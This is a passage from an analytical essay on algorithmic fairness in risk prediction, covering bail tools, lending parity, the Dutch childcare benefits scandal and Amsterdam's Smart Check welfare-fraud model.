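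Giving every child the same food and training would answer only part of the complaint. A child with a gift for writing or carpentry would still have no way to live well, because everything worth having depends on one contest. Fishkin calls such a contest a bottleneck. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access. Even when the selection is legitimate, he would widen severe bottlenecks by creating other routes to a good life. Jain and colleagues worry that algorithms make bottlenecks more severe when many employers screen applicants with similar models, since an applicant who scores badly on one model may then be rejected everywhere.

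### Green's argument

Green begins with the COMPAS dispute, in which many of the tool's defenders preferred sufficiency because they thought a court should judge defendants only on how likely they are to reoffend. He calls this the fair contest response and objects that it treats risk as a neutral fact about a person. He accepts that black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes, over and above any bias in arrest records, and he attributes the difference to past and present discrimination. Correcting the data would therefore not remove the difference. Courts using an accurate tool would look fair while jailing more black defendants because of conditions that discrimination created.

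Other researchers give the formalism response. They measure the trade-offs between several criteria rather than choosing one, and they think algorithms are useful because using them forces people to state those trade-offs openly. Green replies that these researchers are still only comparing ways of choosing whom to detain, and leave out the option of detaining far fewer people. A perfect predictor would remove the trade-offs, so under this approach, as under the first, it would be the best possible result.

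In his own diagnosis, the conflict between criteria is troubling when two things are true. Before the decision, a social hierarchy gives one group more of some trait that the institution holds against people. After it, the institution punishes people who have the trait or denies them something they need.

The perfect tool makes this easy to see. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the base rates and let $h$ be the harm of being flagged, for instance 30 days in jail. The difference in average harm between the groups is

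$$(p_A - p_B) \times h = (0.4 - 0.2) \times 30 = 6 \text{ days}$$

Engineers cannot reduce this difference, because the tool already makes no mistakes. If better schools and housing reduced group A's base rate to 30%, the difference would fall to 3 days. If the court detained people for 10 days instead of 30, the difference would fall to 2 days.

For bail, Green's upstream proposals include wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and he cites research linking each to less crime. They also include legalising conduct that governments made criminal to subjugate minorities. Downstream, he wants courts to detain fewer people and support high-risk defendants. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites a study in which detention reduced crime in the short term but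 increased it later, with no net effect. If that finding holds generally, courts could cut detention with less harm to public safety than the perfect tool's 600 correct flags suggest.

Algorithms have a smaller role in this programme. They can help officials clear old criminal records or find the people who most need support.

Green describes his approach as an escape from the impossibility result. Equal base rates would provide one. With lower stakes alone, an imperfect tool would still violate at least one criterion, though unequal error rates are much easier to accept in sending people bus tickets than in sending them to jail.

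### Criteria that a perfect predictor always meets

In 2021, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell gave the name "bias preserving" to fairness metrics that a perfect predictor always satisfies, because, as Green explains, such metrics take existing social conditions as a neutral baseline. Separation, sufficiency and calibration within groups are bias preserving. So is equality of the false positive share, since a perfect predictor has no false positives. Statistical parity is not bias preserving, and the perfect tool violates it by 20 percentage points.

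The name "bias preserving" fits only when the difference in base rates itself results from bias. If group A were people with convictions for violence and group B were people with clean records, few would say the tool was preserving a bias.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, offer a different reason not to fault a criterion because a perfect predictor satisfies it. They think group criteria are meant to check how an institution's departures from an ideal distribution affect different groups. If every individual gets what the ideal requires, there are no departures to check. This is a sensible account of what error rates are useful for, but it absolves the court only if the ideal is to detain everyone who would commit a crime.

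Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that the usual fairness criteria take the decision-maker's goal as given. Kasy and Abebe use "merit" to mean whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly, and hired everyone whose work was worth more than the wage, would satisfy sufficiency by definition. Nobody applying the criterion would have to consider whether profit should decide who gets a job, or who chose profit as the goal.

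They also show that a change can satisfy a fairness criterion and increase inequality. Imagine 200 disadvantaged people who start with nothing and 200 others who start with one unit of income. Half of each group are productive, and a job adds one unit. While the government subsidises hiring from the disadvantaged group, the employer hires all 200 disadvantaged people and the 100 productive people from the other group. Sufficiency fails because only half of the disadvantaged recruits are productive, while all the other recruits are. Everyone has one unit except 100 people who have two. If the government ends the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, which satisfies sufficiency exactly. Now 100 people have nothing, 200 have one unit and 100 have two.

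Kasy and Abebe then used the COMPAS data to estimate how scores affect time in jail, and compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the other, they gave the maximum score to everyone who was rearrested and the minimum to everyone else.

| | Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk (black / white) | Average days in jail (black / white) | Gap in days |
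|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Perfect prediction satisfies sufficiency but leaves the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged. It also adds 13 days to each group's average, though part of that increase probably comes from giving every future reoffender the maximum score. The adjusted scores halve the gap but violate sufficiency more than the actual scores do. Under them, white defendants spend about seven more days in jail on average, and black defendants about four fewer. These estimates all assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics differed in their scores only by chance, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

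In a later review, *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) recommends that researchers study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

### Why not simply require parity?

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) explains why it is often a mistake for an institution worried about unequal conditions to adopt statistical parity as its rule. Parity might appeal to such an institution because even a perfect predictor can fail it. The paper compares work on fairness criteria with ideal theory in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. In the simplest version, any policy that closes a gap between the two counts as progress. Researchers do something similar on a small scale when they decide that some quantity would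 be equal in a fair world, measure the inequality in a model's output, and adjust the model until the inequality disappears.

Requiring parity can go wrong because gaps between groups can have different causes. Fazelpour and Lipton note that American universities have a disparity between white and Asian students and another between white and black students. Both violate parity, but the first appears to favour Asian students despite a history of discrimination against them, while discrimination helped produce the second. An admissions office cannot determine which disparity to correct from a formula that treats all groups symmetrically.

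The wrong correction can hurt the people it is meant to help. In one study, researchers applied a fair learning method to graduate admissions in computer science. The method had to accept men and women at equal rates without using applicants' sex, so it used their subfields as a substitute. It favored applicants in human–computer interaction, which more women choose, and disadvantaged those in machine learning, including women, even though the department had the fewest women in that subfield.

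Decisions can also be unjust even when they satisfy parity. A judge who refuses parole to everybody, whatever the facts, treats all groups equally. Each prisoner can still complain of being denied what they were owed, and that complaint would be just as valid if there were only one prisoner.

Fazelpour and Lipton favour a non-ideal approach, in which people start from an actual complaint, work out what is causing the problem, and then decide who should fix it. They can still use ideals as guesses about what might help, but should revise any that don't. For the perfect tool, this means focusing on the reasons for the 20-point gap and the effects of each possible remedy, rather than on the gap itself.

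### How parity can harm the group it favours

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out the effects of one remedy in a model of bank lending. A borrower who repays a loan gains a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse one. If a person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, a loan changes their score on average by

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

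where $c_+$ is the gain from repaying and $c_-$, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan, and dividing by the size of the group, gives the change in the group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. The bank earns 1 unit on a loan that is repaid and loses 4 on a default. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying and 800 have a 50% chance. Group B has 9,000 people, of whom 5,400 have a 90% chance and 3,600 have a 50% chance. A bank that maximizes profit lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of group A and 60% of group B. These borrowers gain 35 points on average, so group A's mean score rises by 7.

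Now a regulator requires equal lending rates. Group B is so much larger that the bank would rather make some bad loans in group A than give up good ones in group B. It lends to 60% of each group, which triples the number of loans in group A. The extra 400 borrowers in group A lose 25 points each on average, so the group's mean score falls by 3 points instead of rising by 7.

Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's average score against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve rises while the bank lends to people who are likely to repay, then falls. In their example, it peaks at 20% and drops below zero at 48%. They prove that equal lending rates, whether across whole groups or only among people who would repay, can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In their model, a profit-seeking bank never causes a decline, assuming defaults hurt the bank enough to make it at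 least as cautious as a borrower ought to be. Simulations with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

The result shows one way parity rules can backfire, but it does not show that they usually do. Harm is less likely if the bank has been underestimating how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, which is often why people want such a rule. The model also assumes that being refused a loan does not harm a person. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead try to raise the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit. This would require an accurate model of how loans affect people, which a bank may not have.

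### A prediction and a camera

Whether it is fair to act on a flag may depend on why the flag is accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from past crime records. The other searches footage from cameras spread evenly across a city when someone reports a violent crime, and directs officers to the scene. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where more of the violent crime happens, so innocent residents there face more mistaken stops under either system. Yet many people would find the predictive system less fair.

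Loi and colleagues argue that existing theories don't account for this reaction. The two systems could have equal error rates and the difference would remain. Race affects the output of both, through segregation and poverty. Both add new burdens to old injustices. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence a sign of the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
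3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Check whether the evidence would still be a sign of the outcome there.

Evidence passes this test if it would support the same conclusion in a just society. Footage of a robbery passes because it would show a robbery in any society. Records of past crime in a poor neighbourhood fail because they predict more crime there largely as a result of segregation and lack of investment, which have concentrated poverty. Records of theft at a busy railway station pass because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

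Evidence that fails the test can still be true. Loi and colleagues conclude that institutions should be more cautious about using such evidence to punish people, and that they have an extra reason to use it to help them. If unstable housing predicts that a drug won't work because patients can't store it or get to appointments, a hospital should help them with storage and transport instead of refusing the drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, the evidence passes the test even when poverty caused the diabetes, and extra support at the hospital would not make the drug effective.

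With this test, a critic of the perfect tool can object more precisely that the flags may be accurate only because of segregation, and that the court is using them to jail people. But the test sets no standard for how much caution is enough, and it requires a judgment about a society nobody has seen. It also leaves out the people in a segregated neighbourhood who are the most likely victims of crimes committed there, and who might reasonably want the police to use every accurate forecast, regardless of why it is accurate.

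### Scarce places and accurate scores

Using scores to help people raises a further problem, since most programmes cannot help everyone who needs it. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study what happens when an agency ranks people and has room for only a few. If two groups' average risks differ by $\Delta$, the ratio of their chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to

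$$\exp(t \cdot \rho \cdot \Delta)$$

where $t$ is the threshold, which rises as places become scarcer, and $\rho$ now stands for how accurately the scores rank people, from 0 to 1. Their simulation used two groups whose average risks were half a standard deviation apart. Under its assumptions, the higher-risk group's chance of selection is the following multiple of the other group's:

| | Half of all people selected | One in twenty selected |
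|---|---|---|
| Rough ranking ($\rho = 0.2$) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Accurate ranking ($\rho = 1$) | 1.5 | 2.9 |

A rough ranking selects some people from the lower-risk group through random mistakes, which disappear as the ranking improves. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in records from a Toronto child welfare agency and in American data on breast cancer. With the cutoff set at the top 5% of scores, the Toronto system selected 9.1% of families served by inner-city teams and 3.2% of those served by outer teams. The cancer model selected 8.8% of black patients and 4.5% of white patients.

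"Trap" is a loaded word here. The cancer model selected more black patients because it predicted that more of them would die within five years. If selection means faster treatment, a less accurate ranking would take places from patients in greater danger. The result is also about ratios, whereas the gap in percentage points shrinks in the simulation as places become scarcer, from about 20 when half are selected to about 5 when one in twenty is. Moon and colleagues defend ratios because a group with almost no chance of selection experiences the programme as closed. They suggest that agencies put similar cases into bands and draw lots within each band, or increase the number of places.

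Adding places may be a better investment than improving predictions, even for an agency that only wants to find the people in greatest need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used records on 274,515 German jobseekers to predict who would be out of work for more than a year. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers predicted to be unemployed longest would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that screened 25% would find 56%.

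Screening a few more percent of the population usually found more of the people in need than improving the model to explain the same number of extra percentage points of variation. Improving the model helped more when it was close to useless or, if the office had enough capacity, close to perfect. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper did only slightly worse than the complicated model, and an office could make up the difference by screening a few more people. Improving the model could still be the better choice where screening more people is expensive, since a better model may cost less than a new caseworker.

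These findings rest on the assumption that a false positive does no harm. That is reasonable when a jobseeker gets an unnecessary offer of training, but it would be wrong for Ruth, whose rent money stops when the office flags her by mistake.

### What an agency can do

A court cannot desegregate a city, and its officials may reasonably ask why they are responsible for a gap that began long before anyone came before a judge. Fazelpour and Lipton agree that no single decision-maker can end all disparities, and they interpret the impossibility result as reflecting this, since a court controls its own predictions but not the society that produced the data. But the court also controls much of what happens to the people it flags. It can offer transport to hearings, shorten detention or reserve it for fewer charges, as far as the law allows. Responsibility for the perfect tool's 20-point gap therefore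 divides fairly naturally. Legislatures and housing and school agencies are responsible for most of the difference in base rates, and the court is responsible for how much that difference harms people.

A second objection is that rejecting a tool leaves defendants with the judges they already have, who may be worse. Green replies that a tool and the status quo are not the only options, because many other reforms exist. This is true, but it doesn't help a defendant whose hearing is tomorrow in a court that has adopted none of them. Reformers could also support a better tool now and less detention later. Green resists this on the grounds that risk tools make preventive detention look legitimate and so hinder the larger reforms. That may be right, but it is a prediction about politics, and reformers have also used evidence from the same tools to argue against detention.

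The levelling-down objection to strict equality is that one can achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when there are only forty units. If each person got four units, all ten would die. Hertweck and colleagues also discuss alternatives, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible, or making sure that as many people as possible have enough.

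Parity rules are open to this objection. In the lending example, if group B also had 1,000 people, the bank would meet the rule by cutting its lending in group B from 60% to 20%. It would refuse 400 good borrowers, and group A would gain nothing. Green's proposals mostly avoid the problem, since lower base rates and shorter detention make some people better off without making others worse off. Measures of inequality need more care. Kasy and Abebe allow an auditor to use the variance of outcomes, which would be zero if a court jailed everyone for a year, even though the same outcome would score very badly on a welfare measure that gives extra weight to the worst-off.

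The remaining objection is that substantive equality gives an auditor nothing to test. Green answers with a flowchart for agencies worried about discrimination in a decision. They first consider whether the disparities in their data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether their decisions make a hierarchy worse. If neither is true, they can use the ordinary formal criteria. Otherwise, they look for upstream and downstream reforms, and only then consider whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

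The flowchart usefully puts the choice of reform before the choice of model and specifies when formal criteria are appropriate. An agency that had to publish its answers would at least have to defend them. But Green admits that the questions have no neutral answers, and that supporters of formal criteria tend to answer no to the first two, even for bail. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in the answers. That proposal addresses who should judge, but two honest auditors could still follow the flowchart and reach opposite conclusions about the same court.

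Kasy and Abebe come closer to providing a test. The auditor first chooses an outcome that matters to the people affected, a measure of inequality or welfare, and a population. She then estimates how the decision changes that measure for different kinds of people, identifies who would receive different decisions under a new algorithm, and adds up the effects. She needs data in which similar people received different decisions more or less by chance. With such data, she could tell a court that replacing the adjusted COMPAS scores with the original ones would widen the racial gap in jail time by about eleven days. She could not conclude from that number that the gap reflects a racial hierarchy, which is where Green's flowchart begins.

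## When the practice itself is in question

A critic who thinks that courts shouldn't jail anyone because of a prediction has little use for a comparison of the days that black and white defendants spend in jail. Such critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The logical claim is that a formal criterion compares people within a practice, so meeting it can't show that the practice is justified. The empirical claim is that meeting it makes an unjustified practice look acceptable. The logical claim is close to provable, but the evidence for the empirical claim is patchy.

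### Two offices with the same table

Suppose two welfare offices use the same model and flag the same 1,000 claimants. One office asks them for a tenancy agreement, while the other cuts off their benefits for life. The inputs, scores, flags and recorded outcomes are identical, so every formal criterion gives the same result for both offices. The general argument is:

1. A formal criterion depends only on a model's inputs, outputs and recorded outcomes.
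2. Two practices can match in all of these and still differ in what they do to people, or why.
3. That difference can make one practice justified and the other unjustified.

Meeting a formal criterion, or all of them together, therefore can't show that a practice is justified.

An auditor could record the treatment too, as Kasy and Abebe do when they count days in jail. But a count of days only measures the harm, and people still have to decide how much harm is acceptable and for what purpose. The argument applies only when a model passes an audit, since a defect in the model may be reason enough to stop using it.

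### The mulching machine

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the logical point with a satire written as a conference paper. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses photographs to identify those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. Keyes and colleagues pose as researchers helping the company become fair, accountable and transparent.

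Their audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but as few as 0.7% of some other groups. The engineers respond by collecting more data on everyone else, after which it selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the gap has narrowed only because more people in the other groups are killed. The drone now tells each person which variables led to the decision, including how many birthday cards they got from relatives, and gives them ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and the company offers them a replacement old person at a discount.

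Comparing different groups in the audit would not make the practice any more acceptable. A test by age would find an enormous disparity, but the company could pass that test too if it chose people of all ages by lottery. The satire is less convincing about accountability, because ten seconds with the company's own call centre is a weak form of appeal and a real court would shut the company down.

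One clear case is enough to prove that a system can meet a fairness criterion and still be indefensible, and the satire provides one. It doesn't prove that any real welfare office resembles Logan-Nolan. Most people accept the purposes of bail and fraud checks, so a critic of those practices needs a separate argument. The satire isn't evidence for the empirical claim either, because it works only if readers see through the audit.

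Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026), in *Slurry-as-a-Service*, extend the joke to language models that developers adapt to the values of different communities. Their fictional company measures success by how closely the rate at which it kills each group matches the rate the community prefers. In a footnote, they explain that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough, but that they don't think all such work is evil.

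### Does a pass make people accept a practice?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) studied eight systems used for decisions such as bail, hiring and lending. They found that developers commonly advertise these systems as fair but rarely explain what they mean by fairness. The hiring company HireVue, for example, promised "Fast. Fair. Flexible." on its front page.

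This is evidence of what sellers hope buyers will believe, but it doesn't show whether anyone believed it. A direct test would be to describe the same practice to two groups of people, tell only one group that the practice had passed a fairness audit, and compare how many in each group found it acceptable. The results could still be hard to interpret. In *What is legitimate decision support?*, Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) distinguish what people accept as legitimate from what they should accept, and warn that people may have no opinion until a researcher asks for one.

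They also describe a case that suggests the opposite. Around 1970, the RAND Corporation worked out where New York should put its fire stations. The project succeeded technically, but it caused so much controversy, including with the trade unions, that its recommendations had far less effect than planned. Ofqual's accuracy tests didn't reassure English students either. People who lose something concrete may be harder to persuade with a technical result than officials and buyers, who lose nothing.

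### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to what they call "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about the person based on that prediction. To see which objections depend on unfairness between groups, suppose that base rates are equal and that a model meets statistical parity, separation and sufficiency but still makes mistakes.

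| Objection | Example | Does it survive a perfectly fair model? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra help is wasted | Yes |
| The target differs from what the institution cares about | Courts care about crime but record arrests | Yes |
| The people scored differ from those in the training data | In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Yes, since the tool can overstate everyone's risk equally |
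| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice | Yes |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates | Mostly not |
| Proper appeals use up the time the model was meant to save | Defendants can't correct wrong criminal records behind a COMPAS score | Yes |
| People adapt their behaviour to the score | Borrowers take out store cards they don't need | Yes |

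Six of the seven objections still stand. The seventh, about groups, also stands in part, because equalising a model's results across groups doesn't change the conditions that made the groups different.

However, none of the seven is an objection to the practice itself. Wang and colleagues leave out demands such as an overhaul of criminal justice because officials can dismiss them as outside their control. They argue instead that these systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer. Good answers would remove objections to the model but wouldn't show that a court should detain people for what they might do.

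Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in all eight systems, though the evidence for a life insurance model was all partial or circumstantial. They drew the objections from past controversies and then picked especially consequential systems, so it isn't surprising that the objections applied.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Their example of a system without proper appeals is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They say an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, but the official inquiries describe the algorithm as only one part of the scandal.

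The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. When the government designed the system, its official advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the cabinet refused because the tax office had to operate like a machine and exceptions would get in the way.

In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed other benefits using fake addresses, and the tax office began checking many more applications before paying. A self-learning model selected suspicious ones for staff to examine. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens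 of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that the indicator could give people who weren't Dutch citizens higher risk scores.

The tax office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider. Officials said 80% of such parents were in the wrong, but they had no data to support that figure. In one case the tax office stopped payments even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

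A check could ruin a family because of what officials called the "all or nothing" approach. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,800, and the parents pay only €1,000 of their €1,200 share. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by €180. The tax office instead cut it to zero and demanded the full €10,800, which the parents had already spent on childcare. A missing signature could have the same result. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, the parents couldn't get a personal repayment plan and had to repay everything within 24 months. Officials often based this suspicion on parents' lateness in reporting that the childcare had stopped.

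The law didn't explicitly require any of this. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the tax office that it could reduce allowances proportionately, and called the strict reading "arguable". The tax office chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. The inquiry found that the tax office took the court's approval as legitimising its choice, and then also applied the rule to administrative errors. This is perhaps the best evidence for something like the empirical claim, although the approval came from a court, not a fairness test.

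Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused and that social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) puts the number of children at 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal. The second article describes a couple whose penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose two daughters went into care.

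The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed parliament, the government and the courts. It found that the rules no longer distinguished fraud from mistakes, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

### What equal error rates would have changed

Equal error rates would have reduced one of these harms, the extra suspicion of foreigners. Suppose 10,000 Dutch families and 2,000 foreign families have done nothing wrong, and the model flags 5% of the Dutch families and 15% of the foreign families. Then 500 Dutch and 300 foreign families face a check. If the tax office equalises the rates without changing the total, it checks about 667 Dutch and 133 foreign families. This is a real gain, because discrimination by the state is wrong in itself, but 800 innocent families still face the all-or-nothing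 rule.

Many of the families who suffered might not have counted as errors. The tax office treated an application with a missing signature as incorrect, so a family that lost €10,800 over a signature would probably have been a true positive in its records.

Equal error rates in the model wouldn't have stopped the action against whole groups, reduced the repayments or changed the court's rulings either. Parents who tried to find out what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A proportionate rule would have helped far more. A family that the model wrongly selected because of its nationality would still have suffered discrimination, but it wouldn't have lost its home over €200.

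### Three replies

Defenders of formal criteria can accept all of this and reply that nobody designed a criterion to settle whether a practice is legitimate. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch computer scientist, reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she explains that these methods can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects for a job, but cannot determine whether the difference is justified. This reply is a good defence of researchers who are this careful, but not of vendors who call a product fair without explaining what they mean.

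Another reply is that human discretion is often worse. Dutch caseworkers tended to assume parents were acting in bad faith, though no model required them to, and often nobody else reviewed their findings of malice. Still, the scandal isn't a simple argument against discretion, since a hardship clause would have given officials more of it.

Human bias may also be harder to see than algorithmic bias, depending on who is looking. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* points out that a victim can sometimes recognise discrimination from an official's behaviour, whereas an algorithm gives no such sign. An auditor with the records, however, can detect bias more easily in an algorithm than in an official, for the reasons Kleinberg and his co-authors gave.

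The reply I would expect critics to find hardest to dismiss is that a measured disparity can itself discredit a practice.

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency used a few simple rules to choose which students to check for wrongly claimed grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the resulting discrimination against students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years and affected more than 350,000 students. The paper measures bias by statistical parity, one of the simplest criteria. The responsible minister apologised in 2024. Oregon abandoned a child welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar tool used in Allegheny County.

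A system can be stopped for reasons other than disparities. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) includes SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court halted because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Stopping one system may also leave the wider practice in place. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) quotes the data protection authority as saying that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal. And a disparity can discredit a practice only if the harm is unequal, but Logan-Nolan's engineers left hardly any disparity to report.

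### Should governments profile claimants at all?

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. Amnesty's Alexander Laufer argues that data about people are never objective, so predictions of fraud inevitably single out groups that have already suffered discrimination. In Laufer's words, "There is no technical way to fix societal issues." Claimants in Amsterdam raised similar objections to a model that the city had tried hard to make fair.

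A ban on profiling has drawbacks, which depend on what replaces it. With its model, Ruth's office caught 240 frauds and stopped 760 honest people. If it chose 1,000 people at random, it would catch about 40 frauds and stop about 960 honest people. Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody is accused by being checked at random, and that random checks don't repeatedly single out people who resemble past suspects. The office could also make fewer checks, or pay first and check later. Ruth would probably care more about getting her rent money on time than about how the office picked her.

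Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks that profiling should be possible in some cases if governments do it properly. She adds that doing it properly is expensive, and that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money. Prevention would also avoid the solutionism trap.

In November 2026 the British government scrapped a plan to let officials see the savings of people claiming Universal Credit, according to Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model to choose which claims to review, with staff making the decisions. The department told Parliament that it is expanding these reviews as part of its work on fraud, error and debt, and that it expects this work to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31.

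The Dutch tax office also had a savings target. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered that amount every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. The 2024 inquiry concluded that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none. Britain's target doesn't have to lead to the same result, but it combines savings from fraud and honest mistakes. What happens to claimants who make mistakes will probably depend more on the rules for repayment and appeal than on the model's error rates.

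## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model to screen benefit applications in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal came to light, and its officials were determined to do better. Over the next four years, they chose a model that people could inspect, tested it for bias, ran the same test on their own caseworkers and consulted claimants. They then tried the model on real applications and stopped because they were dissatisfied with the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems that governments actually use. Amsterdam's model is an exception because the city gave journalists the model's code and error counts.

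Amsterdam's officials wanted to avoid what had happened in Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked everyone on welfare by a risk score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The 315 inputs included age, gender, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. The model's programmers had written a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

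### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworker's initial review, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim.

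The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It had 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at 0.56.

A flag did not automatically stop anyone's benefits. In *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city promised that one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

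The model was trained to predict whether an application was "worth investigating", and the city admitted that staff had interpreted this label subjectively. A false positive is therefore an application that the model flagged but a member of staff judged not worth investigating.

### One model, four criteria

Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Who is worse off |
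|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in three of the four comparisons, by very different margins. A non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order was 70% more likely to be flagged than a similar Dutch applicant. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so someone who judges fairness by sufficiency could say that the model was too hard on the Dutch.

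Dividing the false positive share in the table by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group's applications that staff had judged not worth investigating, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The base rates, the proportions judged worth investigating, are therefore 60% and 47%. If the model had been as reliable for non-Dutch applicants as it was for Dutch ones, and had missed the same proportion of cases worth investigating, Chouldechova's equation would give a false positive rate of 43% for non-Dutch applicants. The actual rate was 44%, so the difference in base rates is enough to produce nearly the whole gap in false positive rates between the groups.

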